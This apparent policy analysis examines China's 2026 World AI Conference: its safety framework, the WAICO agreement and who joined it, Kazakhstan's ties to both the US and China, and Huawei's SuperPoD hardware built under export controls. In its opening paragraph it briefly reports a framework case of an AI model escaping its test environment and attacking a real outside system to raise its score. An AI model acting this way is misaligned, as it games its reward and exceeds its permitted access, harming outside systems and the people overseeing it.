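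It is unclear how much of this was Xi's doing. TC260 had published the first edition in 2024 and the second in 2025, so a new one was due anyway. The box also describes a model that broke out of its test environment and attacked a real outside system to improve its score. This closely resembles the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's system on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which would have alarmed the drafters whatever Xi had said.

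Xi's speech also used phrases that came from experts. "Inherent and secondary" risks appeared in TC260's 2025 edition, then in Xi's speech, and again in the 2026 edition. "Always under human control" also started with an expert committee. The speech seems to have confirmed and strengthened ideas that specialists were already promoting. That is a smaller effect than setting a new direction, but it could help the specialists a lot when they ask for money or attention.

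The old concerns remain. TC260 also lists illegal content, unsuitable training data and export controls as safety risks. It says "individual countries" use export controls to cut off the global supply of chips, software and tools. Sheehan had likewise cautioned against reading too much into Xi's reference to "emergency response", because China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI was mainly about content.

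The framework isn't binding, but it can preview technical standards and possibly regulations, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted about the second edition. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the television program *News 1+1* that regulators can use the new edition as a yardstick for companies. The Cyberspace Administration appears to like this method. It has been slow to issue binding rules since those on generative AI and maintains its influence through the yearly updates, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

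Schaefer's forecast of tighter regulation has so far come only partly true. Concordia AI reported that experts had drafted AI laws by mid-October, but expert drafts are far from being enacted law.

TC260 warned that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers can't fix every copy, but it also warned that outsiders can hardly inspect the safeguards of closed models. By the end of October, China had new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI described as "not the end of open weight". Schaefer and Sheehan had both expected open releases to continue for now. Sheehan's reading fits the new controls somewhat better, because Xi had never promised that China would keep releasing its best models.

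## Which governments and international organizations come, and why?

Most governments that send senior officials to Shanghai are from the developing world, and in 2026 the highest-ranking guests came from Central and Southeast Asia. The UN was at first represented by one industrial agency, but its presence has since grown to include the Secretary-General. Western governments send few people of any rank, and official accounts name no US official at any of the conferences since the event took its diplomatic title in 2024.

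Visitors come for training, technology, trade deals and time with Chinese leaders. Many also want to stay on good terms with the US, so attending is fairly weak evidence that a government supports China's ideas about AI. Signing the WAICO agreement is stronger evidence, but Kazakhstan signed it three weeks after joining a rival American initiative.

### Who came?

The organizers publish totals but no list of delegations by country or rank. The table therefore covers only guests that officials or reporters have named or described.

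| Rank | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads of state or government | None named | None named | Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Thailand |
| Ministers and deputy prime ministers | Roundtable of over 30 countries, no names | Meeting of over 30 countries and organizations, no names | Deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, among others |
| Heads of international organizations | UNIDO, New Development Bank | ASEAN | UN, New Development Bank |
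| Envoys and other senior officials | President of Brazil's supreme court | French president's AI envoy | None named |
| Diplomats posted in China | Embassies and consulates, no names | None named | None named |
| Video only | None named | UN Secretary-General | None named |

Foreign governments sent higher-ranking representatives in 2026. Photographs in Xinhua's *2026 World AI Conference opens in Shanghai* (2026) show President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, Hun Manet and Anutin Charnvirakul, speaking in the hall. Xi's own attendance probably explains much of the rise in rank, since national leaders like to meet their counterparts.

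The earlier guests show a less clear regional pattern. Two of the three guests China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named in 2024 were Brazilian, but one of them, Dilma Rousseff, runs a bank headquartered in Shanghai, where the conference is held. Indiplomacy (2025) reported that the 2025 keynote speakers included Kao Kim Hourn, the head of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

The organizers counted 102 countries and international organizations in 2026, but only 29 of them signed the WAICO agreement. Most of the countries therefore came without joining, unless nearly half of the 102 were organizations. Some officials had another reason to be in China that month. According to Tanner and colleagues, the conference fell within the "digital weeks" of APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies, and APEC's digital ministers were due to meet on 23 July.

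### The ministerial meetings

According to Concordia AI, the first ministerial meeting, in 2024, was a roundtable where more than 30 nations discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety, limits that nobody should cross. The second, in 2025, brought together over 30 other countries and international organizations. Only the second figure includes organizations, so the number of countries may have fallen.

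More is known about the Chinese speakers in 2025 than about their guests. Science minister Yin Hejun called technological monopolies and the gap in access to AI major challenges. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu talked about closing that gap, and Mayor Gong Zheng described Shanghai's approach. The participants also discussed preventing risks and keeping AI controllable, but the official summary gave these topics little emphasis. Concordia AI concluded that the meeting was mainly about cooperation among developing countries, that it had no immediate results and that its significance was unclear.

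The meeting may have mattered more than it seemed to at the time, because Ma invited the visitors to help with the initial design of the cooperation organization that Li Qiang had just proposed. A year later, 29 governments signed its founding agreement. The meeting was at least a convenient place to recruit members, though no government has publicly said that it decided to join because of what it heard there.

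The 2026 High-Level Meeting seems to be the successor to these gatherings, and it was much larger, with about 80 delegations. But Liu Bin, the Chinese official the Foreign Ministry named, is an assistant minister, a rank below Ma, and few ministers would travel far for a meeting at that level. The meeting probably grew by taking in more junior delegations, while the senior guests went to the signing ceremony and the opening.

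### The United Nations

At the 2023 conference, UNIDO, the UN's industrial agency, founded a global alliance on AI in manufacturing. A year later, UNIDO's director general, Gerd Müller, brought a delegation to launch the alliance's Shanghai center. Müller warned that the AI gap between rich and poor countries was widening, according to UNIDO's *WAIC 2024* (2024).

In September 2024, UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the opening of China's first international workshop on AI capacity building, which the Shanghai government had prepared, as Ma noted in *Enhancing AI Capacity Building and Promoting Fair and Inclusive Global AI Governance* (2024). In a video for the July 2025 conference, Guterres called AI governance "a defining test of international cooperation".

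A year later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres came in person. He watched the WAICO signing and met Foreign Minister Wang Yi, according to *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A photograph in UN News' *Guterres* (2026) shows him meeting Xi.

Guterres's speech gave China a lot to quote. In *Secretary-General* (2026), he called WAICO the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success". But he also said that every nation needs a seat at the table, and that the table "has now been built" through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's own forum, which had met in Geneva earlier that month. He was politely reminding his audience that the UN doesn't regard WAICO as the main place for these talks.

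Guterres also asked for support for two UN projects to help developing countries: a Global Fund for AI and a network of training centers, for which over 20 countries, including China, had already nominated institutions. He wanted protection of human rights, human control over every life-and-death decision, and common approaches to testing and risk assessment. He said nobody should give a child an AI system that hasn't been proven safe. He called on every major AI company to disclose its full environmental footprint and to run on renewable energy by 2030.

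The Chair's Statement, which China published a few hours later, meets some of these requests. It supports the Geneva dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI and calls for monitoring AI's energy use. It also gives the UN a "central role" in global governance, which is stronger than the "important role" in Xi's speech that morning. But the text Jiemian published doesn't mention human rights, children, life-and-death decisions, the network or the fund.

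China must have drafted most of the statement before Guterres spoke, so the omissions aren't a response to his speech. But the drafters could have anticipated several of his points, because eleven days earlier in Geneva he had proposed a child safety pledge and renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons.

### Europeans and Americans

Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for AI, is the most senior European government representative known to have spoken at the conference since 2024. At the 2025 opening she stressed "an urgent need" for global action, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). Her visit seems partly meant to return a courtesy. France had hosted the Paris summit that February, where China endorsed the final statement and the US and Britain refused to.

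No European head of government spoke in 2026. The Shanghai Municipal Government correctly lists Europe among the home regions of the 29 WAICO founders, but this could mislead because Russia is one of them. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized saw no Western members. The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands had joined the American initiative Pax Silica three weeks earlier. European diplomats may well have been among the 80 delegations at the High-Level Meeting, but if so, their governments didn't publicize it.

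The evidence on US officials differs a little from year to year:

- In 2024, China Daily's report of G20 delegations and foreign consulates leaves room for an American diplomat, but nobody named one.
- In 2025, the conference opened days after President Trump announced a plan for US dominance in AI. Briefly's *Inside the Summit Where China Pitched Its AI Agenda to the World*, a short summary of press coverage, contrasts Li's appeal for cooperation with the "isolationist approach" of the Trump administration. This fits an American absence but doesn't prove it. The prominent Americans there, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, held no government office.
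- In 2026, the accounts of the opening, the signing and the High-Level Meeting again name no US official.

A junior diplomat could have attended in any of these years without anyone reporting it. A senior official is much less likely to have attended unreported, since China would have wanted the publicity.

The US government was willing to discuss AI with China and in international meetings. A White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke at the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, and the first formal AI talks between the two governments since Trump's return to office were about to begin. Washington seems to have objected to appearing at an event hosted by China, where its presence would have strengthened a rival organization.

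### What do visitors gain?

China is offering what many governments say they want most. The UN collected over 1,500 written submissions on what the Geneva dialogue should discuss. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A conference mostly about access to AI will appeal to officials more than one about catastrophic risks.

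The training offer is modest. If a hundred countries equally shared the 5,000 places Xi promised over five years, each would get ten a year. Xi's other offers may be worth more. China plans centers for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union, ASEAN and the Arab League, and will extend its AI weather-warning system, MAZU, to 30 countries, according to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026). Storm and flood warnings are useful to almost any government, whatever it thinks of Chinese diplomacy.

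Cheap Chinese models are not a strong reason to attend, because governments can download them without going to Shanghai. Some participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing such models than through its diplomatic promises. But a visit can help governments use the models. At the 2026 conference, China's planning commission presented a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries, which visiting ministers could use as a catalog.

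Many governments also want a say in WAICO's rules, which members that join at the start can influence before they are settled. Brazil's government said WAICO would give members a platform for coordinating strategy and doing joint research, including on open-source systems, bne IntelliNews reported. It is less clear whether smaller members will have much influence over an organization that China proposed and hosts.

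Fear of losing access to American technology adds to the appeal. In the weeks before the 2026 conference, the US government suspended access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, a leading American developer, over security concerns. EU officials responded by stressing digital sovereignty, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Even friends of the US were thinking about alternatives. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates who was in Washington for a Pax Silica event, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners.

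China isn't a fully dependable supplier either, because it has recently introduced its own export controls on AI. The obvious choice for a country that can't build frontier models is to have two suppliers.

### Kazakhstan on both sides

Kazakhstan lies between Russia and China and sells much of its raw material to the West. It calls its foreign policy "multi-vector", which means keeping practical relations with all the big powers and aligning exclusively with none. In 2025 it announced over $20 billion in commercial agreements with the US and upgraded its relations with Russia to an alliance, according to the Caspian Policy Center (2025).

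Kazakhstan took the same approach to AI. On 25 June 2026 Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister responsible for AI, signed the country's accession to Pax Silica in Washington (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*, 2026). The US launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. On 16 July Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO in Shanghai.

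Besides gaining a membership on the trip, Tokayev adopted a trade and economic program for 2027–30 with Xi, and Kazakh and Chinese organizations signed over 70 commercial deals worth more than $15 billion, RANE (2026) reported. Totals like this often include projects that never happen, but a visiting president can still present them at home as a result of the trip.

In return, Tokayev gave a warm speech, calling Xi "a great leader of historic scale" and the founding of WAICO a decision of historic significance, according to Akorda's *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the Kazakh presidency's own account. He offered to host WAICO's first meeting in the capital, Astana, and to host a regional office for Central Asia. He also proposed a "digital bridge" for online trade with China, common standards for testing and certifying AI, and an international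 network of AI schools. He said the planned digital city of Alatau aimed to attract technology companies "first of all, from China".

Tokayev said that Kazakhstan was ready to work with all partners, but he also offered to host the first meeting in his capital, which he didn't need to do just to keep his options open. The offer suggests that he either wanted an important role in WAICO or didn't expect Washington to mind.

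In August, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post described a draft State Department letter telling dozens of countries that the US would exclude them from its coalition if they also joined China's. The draft was addressed to the signatories of a US statement on AI opportunities, but Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groups. According to Kemelova (2026), in *Experts*, the US had not decided whether or when to send the letter.

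A regional news site reported that Paul Kapur, the US assistant secretary of state for the region, visited Astana later that month and expressed concern that Kazakhstan had joined two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. According to Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), it was unclear how the Kazakhs had responded. Soon afterwards, in a kind of public answer, Tokayev told Xinhua that Kazakhstan's approach to fair access to technology was in line with China's, and he praised WAICO again.

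Kazakhstan's memberships in Pax Silica and WAICO don't formally conflict. The Pax Silica declaration isn't binding, though it sets expectations about screening investments and protecting sensitive technology. WAICO is a formal organization, but *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) points out that Kazakhstan's published summary of the agreement contains no commitments on sharing data, access to computing, procurement or controlled technology. The memberships could still conflict later, for example if a data center built with American chips also hosted a WAICO project.

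Minerals are less sensitive. Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium that US civilian reactor operators received. When asked about countries like Kazakhstan in January 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, distinguished between minerals and chip manufacturing. That distinction allows a compromise in which Kazakhstan could stay in the mineral part of Pax Silica and keep out of the most sensitive projects. Reuters did not report any such compromise in the draft letter.

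The uranium also gives Kazakhstan some bargaining power, though less than the figures suggest. Kazakhstan sold uranium to American reactors before Pax Silica existed and could presumably continue after leaving, but it would give up the hope of American investment and technology. China borders Kazakhstan and is one of its leading trading partners. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, told Haidar (2026), in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, that the country was unlikely to abandon AI cooperation with China.

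### Does attendance show support?

There is a decent case that it does. Three foreign heads of state or government spent some of their limited time in Shanghai in 2026, after two years in which none is known to have come. Many visitors also have their own reasons to agree with China. They want more access to AI and more influence over its rules, and would probably want both even if China offered them nothing.

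Only one of the 35 governments that signed the American Pax Silica statement has joined WAICO. This small overlap also suggests that governments are not generally hedging by keeping ties with both sides. As bne IntelliNews notes, it points to broad reluctance among US partners to back the Chinese organization.

But this argument applies to membership, and most countries that came to Shanghai didn't become members. Attending costs little and commits a government to nothing, yet it can bring a trade deal or a meeting with a Chinese minister. For a US partner, attending without signing may be the safest hedge, because it keeps relations with China friendly and gives Washington little to object to. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the opening even though Thailand is a long-standing US ally.

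Hedging also makes sense when nobody knows how AI or American policy will develop. Ian Bremmer, a political analyst, argues in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026) that governments are wary of depending on the US and may not want to bet on Trump policies that might not last. Kemelova goes further, suggesting that countries could benefit from having AI systems that work with everyone else's. That seems optimistic while the US and China are both tightening export controls.

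Attendance mostly shows that governments see something to gain and little to lose. Kazakhstan is less typical than it looks because it hedged by publicly joining both sides, which is the riskiest way to hedge. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows Central Asia, told Azattyq Asia that joining both wasn't a mistake, but that Astana had miscalculated by not expecting an American red line. He also thought American pressure could easily backfire, and that on some issues Kazakhstan wouldn't choose Washington over Beijing.

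## Which foreign companies come, and which stay away?

European industrial companies still come to Shanghai to sell, while the leading US AI developers have hardly ever come. The biggest change is among other American companies. For years, US chip, cloud and car firms sponsored the conference, rented stands or sent executives, but very few of them appear in published accounts of the 2026 edition.

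The decline is hard to measure because the last clear count of foreign exhibitors, just 16, is from 2021. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Guide to WAIC 2024* (2024) forecast over 500 companies, more than half of them foreign or from other parts of China. The city combined these two groups again in 2025. The distinction between foreign and local companies is also unclear. Pudong New Area government's *Pudong showcases AI innovation and industry momentum at 2026 WAIC* (2026) includes products from ABB, a Swiss engineering group, among those of "locally-based companies".

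Foreign speakers made up more than a quarter of the experts in 2026 (432 of 1,568, by the Shanghai Municipal Government's count), up from about a fifth in 2021, when the pandemic kept many people at home. So the decline is in American business participation, not in foreign participation overall.

### How the Americans thinned out

Companies take part in several ways, and some mean much more than others. Sponsors pay to put their names on the event, and exhibitors to show their products. A chief executive who appears on the main stage lends the event some of their own standing. A company whose employees only attend commits to almost nothing.

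American companies were well represented in 2019, when Elon Musk debated Jack Ma and several US chip and software firms sent executives.

American companies pulled back from sponsoring the conference before they pulled back from attending. The number of American sponsors had fallen since 2019, and by July 2023 the chip designer Qualcomm was the only one, Qu reports in *China’s biggest AI conference kicks off this week* in the South China Morning Post. Several other US companies, including Apple, still planned to attend, but OpenAI did not.

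American exhibitors stayed longer. In 2023 Tesla brought a prototype of its humanoid robot, Optimus, and cars with its driver-assistance software, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla joins World AI Conference in Shanghai with its Autopilot cars* (2023). It planned to show its Cybertruck pickup and the second version of Optimus in 2024, according to Teslarati's *Tesla will showcase Cybertruck and Optimus Gen 2 in China* (2024).

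The American presence on the exhibition floor was still strong in 2025. The official hall plan, in Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2025 to showcase global AI innovation in Shanghai* (2025), put Google, Amazon Web Services and Cisco in the core technology hall with Alibaba and Huawei, and Tesla in the industrial hall. Zhu's *WAIC 2025 exhibition draws massive crowds* (2025) reported on the first day that all four American companies were there. The consumer goods company PepsiCo also showed AI products, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Consumer goods giants showcase smart innovation at WAIC 2025* (2025).

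That same month, the American magazine WIRED reported that xAI, Musk's AI company, was the only major US lab to send employees. This seems to contradict the hall plan, since Google, which had a stand, also develops frontier models. Both could be right if WIRED meant employees who work on the models. Zhu noted that the American exhibitors were courting Chinese firms expanding abroad, so Google was probably there to sell advertising and cloud services. WIRED reported only that xAI's employees attended, not that the company exhibited.

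The published lists looked very different a year later. China Daily's preview of the exhibition, *Event serves as innovation platform* (2026), named only European multinationals, which were ABB, Schneider Electric, Carl Zeiss and Siemens. The newspaper's account of the main forum quoted no foreign executive. Leitech, a Chinese technology site, published a long review of the car exhibits that discussed Geely, WeRide and other Chinese companies, but not Tesla. Qualcomm was at least indirectly present, through a vehicle operating system that its Chinese partner ThunderSoft had built for a Qualcomm chip, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Lin-gang companies showcase latest innovations at WAIC*.

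This doesn't prove that the American exhibitors had all stopped coming, since a company could have had a stand that no reporter covered. But in 2025 the organizers advertised Google and Tesla, and they would probably have done so again if they could.

Thome notes that Musk, Schmidt, Kissinger and other earlier guests did not come in 2026, but their absence is weaker evidence that foreign companies are staying away than it seems. Kissinger died in 2023, Schmidt had left Google years before speaking in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton, whom Thome also lists, is an academic. Of these four, only Musk was running a company. Thome describes him as a high-level participant until 2025, but a July report in The Japan Times (2025) already placed his appearances "in years past".

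Shanghai now prefers to advertise scientists. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 takes AI beyond conference halls* (2026) lists Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of machine learning, and the chemist Omar Yaghi among its "big names to watch".

### What do the others sell?

Siemens is the clearest case of a company that comes to sell. It used the 2026 conference to put its Eigen Engineering Agent on general sale in China, Xinhua reported. The agent plans and carries out automation work, such as programming the machines on a production line. It was already in use on a line for electric vehicle brakes in Changzhou, where it cut programming time by roughly 30%, according to Xinhua's *Multinationals plug into China's AI-powered future* (2026). Siemens also showed a prototype, developed with a Chinese partner, that takes apart used battery modules.

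Xiao Song, the head of Siemens China, praised the country's range of industries, its speed and its openness to new technology. Xiao added that AI in industry can't scale up without open "industrial scenarios" and data sharing. In other words, Siemens wants Chinese manufacturers to let its software into their factories and share the data it collects there.

Schneider Electric, the French electrical company, sells equipment for China's AI boom. It has supplied a computing park in Datong, in northern China, and at the 2025 conference it published a report on the energy problems of data centers. Yin Zheng, who runs its business in China and East Asia, told Xinhua that Schneider adapts its products to trends such as the rapid growth in computing. Schneider can profit from a Chinese data center whether the chips in it come from Nvidia or Huawei, so it has little to lose from the growth of Chinese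 chipmakers.

ABB brought AI for carmaking and other advanced manufacturing. One of its partners, the South Korean company SKAI Intelligence, makes artificial training data for industrial robots. SKAI's chief executive, Lee Jae-chul, said the data lets manufacturers test AI vision systems before installing them on production lines.

TG0, a small London company, had two stands for its touch sensors, which go into products such as car seats and shoe insoles. A manager there said in an interview that the hardest part of entering China is the pace of industry, the technical standards and the rules on data, rather than the language. TG0's sensors record people's posture and how they distribute their weight, so the company collects as little data as it can, makes it anonymous and uses it only with permission. The same Xinhua article claims that China's quick, narrowly drafted AI laws have relieved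 foreign companies of their worries, but TG0's experience suggests that complying still takes a lot of work.

Other foreign companies come more as buyers. The cosmetics group L'Oréal uses AI to sort parcels at a center in Suzhou and to design packaging in Shanghai. Vincent Boinay, who heads its China business, credited the country's long-term investment and its many possible uses for AI. The consulting and accounting firm PwC China opened an AI center in Shanghai the same month. Its head, Liu Yaxiao, told Xinhua that more and more overseas clients were choosing Chinese open-source AI. PwC sells advice on such choices, so the claim is partly advertising, but interest in Chinese open-source AI gives foreign firms a decent reason to visit a Chinese AI fair even if they have nothing to sell.

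A few people from American firms also attended. Alex Zhavoronkov, co-chief executive of the drug discovery company Insilico Medicine, promised to keep supporting Chinese health research with talent and resources. Bill Reichert, a partner at the US investment firm Pegasus Tech Ventures, spoke at a side event for young people and had a "wow moment" with glasses that showed live translated subtitles, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Where AI meets Shanghai* (2026).

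These statements are good evidence of what the companies want to sell but poor evidence of what they think about China, because Chinese media collected nearly all of them and people who run businesses in China have good reason to be polite. The headline of Global Times' *Foreign officials, CEOs see AI opportunities with China at WAIC* (2026) includes the words "spectacular" and "impressive". On the opening day, *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China's AI Sector* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gathered comments from nearly 30 business leaders for the Shanghai news service Yicai. Only three of them spoke for foreign companies (Zhavoronkov, Boinay and Lee), and the article doesn't report any of the three mentioning export controls.

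### Why did the American companies thin out?

Export controls are the obvious explanation for why chip companies stay away, since they have little reason to advertise products that they may not sell. The controls do less to explain the absence of other companies. They would not stop Tesla from showing a car, and Google, Amazon Web Services and Cisco were still exhibiting almost three years after the main controls on AI chips were introduced in October 2022. The controls have certainly soured the mood, though. Graylin heard more complaints in Shanghai about them and the US lists of restricted companies than about tariffs.

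The growth of Chinese suppliers fits the timing better. Triolo, who also attended in 2025, was struck by how many more Chinese firms were offering large systems of AI chips in 2026. More than 200 exhibitors specialized in computing, according to China Daily. American sellers therefore face more competition for customers and attention, and the competition may be even harder in cars and robots. This explanation is weaker for the most advanced chips, because there is still demand for Nvidia hardware. Triolo expects Moonshot to keep training its main models on it if the company can get enough.

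The US AI labs differ because they never had much of a presence in China to lose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their leading models in mainland China, and anyone running a public chatbot there must first satisfy Chinese regulators. A stand at the conference would advertise something most visitors couldn't legally use. Even Apple, which sells many phones in China, may need a local model. Graylin reports an allegation that Apple uses Alibaba's Qwen models for its AI features, and earlier reports on Apple's plans for China partly support it.

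Political risk is the remaining explanation, and it probably accounts for most of the change between 2025 and 2026. Xi gave the keynote, and China founded an organization that the US government sees as a rival. DigiChina's introduction to its collection also describes "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models" in the period before the conference. An American chief executive who attended would have heard Xi criticize US security policy and might then have had to explain the trip to Congress.

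If Tesla did stay away from the July conference, its absence may help show whether politics keeps foreign companies away. In March 2026 it showed the Cybertruck and a humanoid robot at an appliance and electronics fair in Shanghai, TechNode (2026) reported. In China Daily's *Tesla exec* (2026), the president of Tesla China called the Shanghai factory "a golden key" to producing robots. So Tesla had no general objection to Chinese trade fairs and had a commercial reason to show its robots in the city. The July conference differed from the March fair mainly in its politics, although Tesla could also have decided that one robot show a year was enough.

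Tension between the governments can't fully explain the absences, because the American exhibitors came in 2025 even though President Trump had published his AI plan that same week. Xi's presence may have made the difference, or companies may have needed a year to adjust their plans. Individual experts seem to face less risk, since Triolo and other Americans took part in the 2026 panels and private meetings. None of this is conclusive, because companies rarely announce why they skipped a trade fair.

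### Whose conduct can the conference influence?

The guidance that Sacks heard in the leaders' speeches matters to Chinese developers, which depend on the government for permits and often for money or computing power. It matters somewhat to foreign companies with business in China. But ABB, for example, has added compliance checks to the way it trains its models and sets up production lines because of Chinese data rules, which would apply to it even without the conference.

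The leading US developers have much less reason to listen. They don't sell their main models in China, so the Chinese government has little to offer them or take away from them. Their absence also makes it harder for Chinese companies to accept burdensome safety measures at the conference, because their strongest competitors aren't there to accept the same ones in return. At the 2024 Seoul summit, by contrast, American developers and the Chinese company Zhipu agreed to the same safety commitments.

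The absence of American companies matters less for robots and factory software. At the 2026 conference, Tony Li, the founder of Keenon Robotics, called for WAICO to set up a framework for assessing the safety of humanoid robots. He also wanted China to use its early lead to shape global standards. So far this is one company's proposal, but many of the firms such a standard would affect were in the exhibition halls, including ABB and a large part of the Chinese robot industry. Factory operators want machines that work together, so these firms would have a commercial reason to agree on a standard.

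The US labs' ideas still reach Shanghai through other people. During a panel on international cooperation, Triolo brought up a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American body through which AI developers would regulate themselves. Triolo suggested that other countries might adopt the idea over time. He could explain the proposal to a Chinese audience, but only someone from Google DeepMind could have committed the company to it.

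## What does the exhibition show about Chinese AI under export controls?

The exhibition shows that Chinese companies can now sell a foreign government a whole AI system, from the chips to the model, but not that those companies can do without American chips. Huawei's main exhibit in 2026 was an eighth of its advertised size, and Chinese labs still rely largely on Nvidia hardware abroad to train their best models.

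The trade fair helps Chinese diplomats by making their offer believable. In 2026 the leaders spoke in one building, and visitors could cross the street to see the machines. Triolo noticed that chip companies usually labelled their machines as tested with, or "ready" for, models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and other leading Chinese developers. A minister worried that Washington might cut off access to American AI could see that China offered an alternative.

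The offer also serves China. In the DigiChina collection, Schaefer argues that the popularity of Chinese open models gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology, because there are no cheap, open American alternatives. The buyer would gain a second supplier but would still depend on its suppliers.

### On the stands

Graylin reports that the exhibition featured more than 100 AI models in 2025 but far fewer a year later, because the market had consolidated. Computing hardware got much of the attention instead. According to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), almost every major computing vendor brought a "supernode", a term for linked systems like Huawei's SuperPoD.

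The supernodes varied a lot. *From chips to systems*, by Zhou and She for Jiemian, reports that Lenovo's had 40 AI chips in one cabinet, Alibaba Cloud's used the company's own processors, and Inspur's used chips from Kunlunxin, a company associated with Baidu. Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai company, showed a chip that stacks memory close to the processor. The company says this lets an old manufacturing process approach the performance of a much newer one, but nobody has independently tested the claim.

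More than 200 companies brought robots. Graylin thinks Washington underestimates China's lead in robot hardware, but the software is weaker and needs the computing power that US controls limit. Even the hardware is less advanced than the demonstrations suggest. Unitree, one of the best-known robot makers, still does roughly 80% of its assembly by hand.

### How does the SuperPoD make up for weaker chips?

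Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD is the clearest example of Chinese engineering under export controls. Eric Xu, the company's rotating chairman, admits that a single Ascend chip lags behind Nvidia's, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 delivers about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 950 can do about a seventh as many of the low-precision calculations useful for running models as Nvidia's newer B300.

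Huawei makes up for this by connecting more chips. A large AI model doesn't fit on one chip. Each chip computes a part of the result and sends it to others, and if the links are slow, expensive chips sit idle while they wait. An ordinary cluster joins servers of about eight chips through a fairly slow network. Huawei extends the fast part of the network much further:

1. Each computing cabinet holds 64 chips.
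2. Sixteen of these cabinets form a group of 1,024 chips. Copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, so Huawei uses optical links between cabinets.
3. Another layer of switches joins eight groups, for a total of 8,192 chips.
4. A common set of communication rules, UnifiedBus, lets the chips treat their separate memories as one large pool.
5. Software divides up the work, ideally so that the chips that exchange the most data are close together.

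In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), Huawei's chairman said that optical cables have the necessary range but used to be too unreliable. Huawei redesigned the components and made the system detect a fault and switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds, so the fault doesn't affect the software.

By Epoch AI's figures, a full SuperPoD can, on paper, do as many low-precision calculations as about 1,200 B300s, or 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. But inside an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. In Huawei's system, data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Huawei doesn't publish the measurements that would show how much this affects performance.

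The design suits "mixture of experts" models, which include many recent ones, better than others. These models send each piece of text to only a few of their many sub-networks. Huawei can spread the sub-networks over many chips, and the messages between them are small, so limited bandwidth is less of a problem.

### The costs

A full SuperPoD has 160 cabinets, 32 of which handle only communication, and takes up 1,000 square meters of floor. The chips alone would cost over $160 million at Epoch AI's assumed price of about $20,000 each.

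The links also use a lot of electricity. For the next model, the Atlas 960, Huawei replaced 40,000 optical modules with 5,500 newer units and saved more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts for each of its 4,096 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

The engineering may be the hardest part. More chips and switches mean more failures, and each time someone has to find the fault, recover the work and restart the job. Software written for Nvidia chips also needs adapting. In October 2023 Huawei and the speech technology company iFlytek launched a large computing platform made entirely in China. Zhou and She learned that it first trained models at about 30% of the efficiency of a similar Nvidia cluster, and that engineers later raised this to between 84% and 93%. The improvement took a lot of work by scarce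 specialists.

Linking chips helps less with the cost of each answer. Training a model is one huge job, so it can be worth paying extra to finish sooner. Answering users consists of many small jobs, and the cost of each depends mostly on how much work a chip does for its price and electricity. Adding weak chips lets a company serve more users, but its costs rise almost as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as the Ascend 950DT, the version made for training and for writing out answers.

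The disadvantage is smaller for some of this work, because a model spends much of its time reading from memory while it writes an answer, and the two chips may offer the same memory speed per dollar. Fast links also help when a model is spread over many chips. Graylin is probably right that large systems are considerably less effective at lowering the cost of answers, but the raw chip comparison makes the problem look bigger than it is. A Lenovo representative told Jiemian that many Chinese buyers already use supernodes mainly to run models and look closely at the cost of the output.

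### What could customers buy?

The machine Huawei exhibited had 1,024 chips, filled almost half a wall, and had roughly the computing power of two Nvidia racks. Graylin describes it as an 8,192-chip system, but that is the planned maximum. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026* (2026) mentions 16 computing cabinets, while Zhou and She counted 20 cabinets in all. Both are probably right, since a full system has one communication cabinet for every four computing cabinets.

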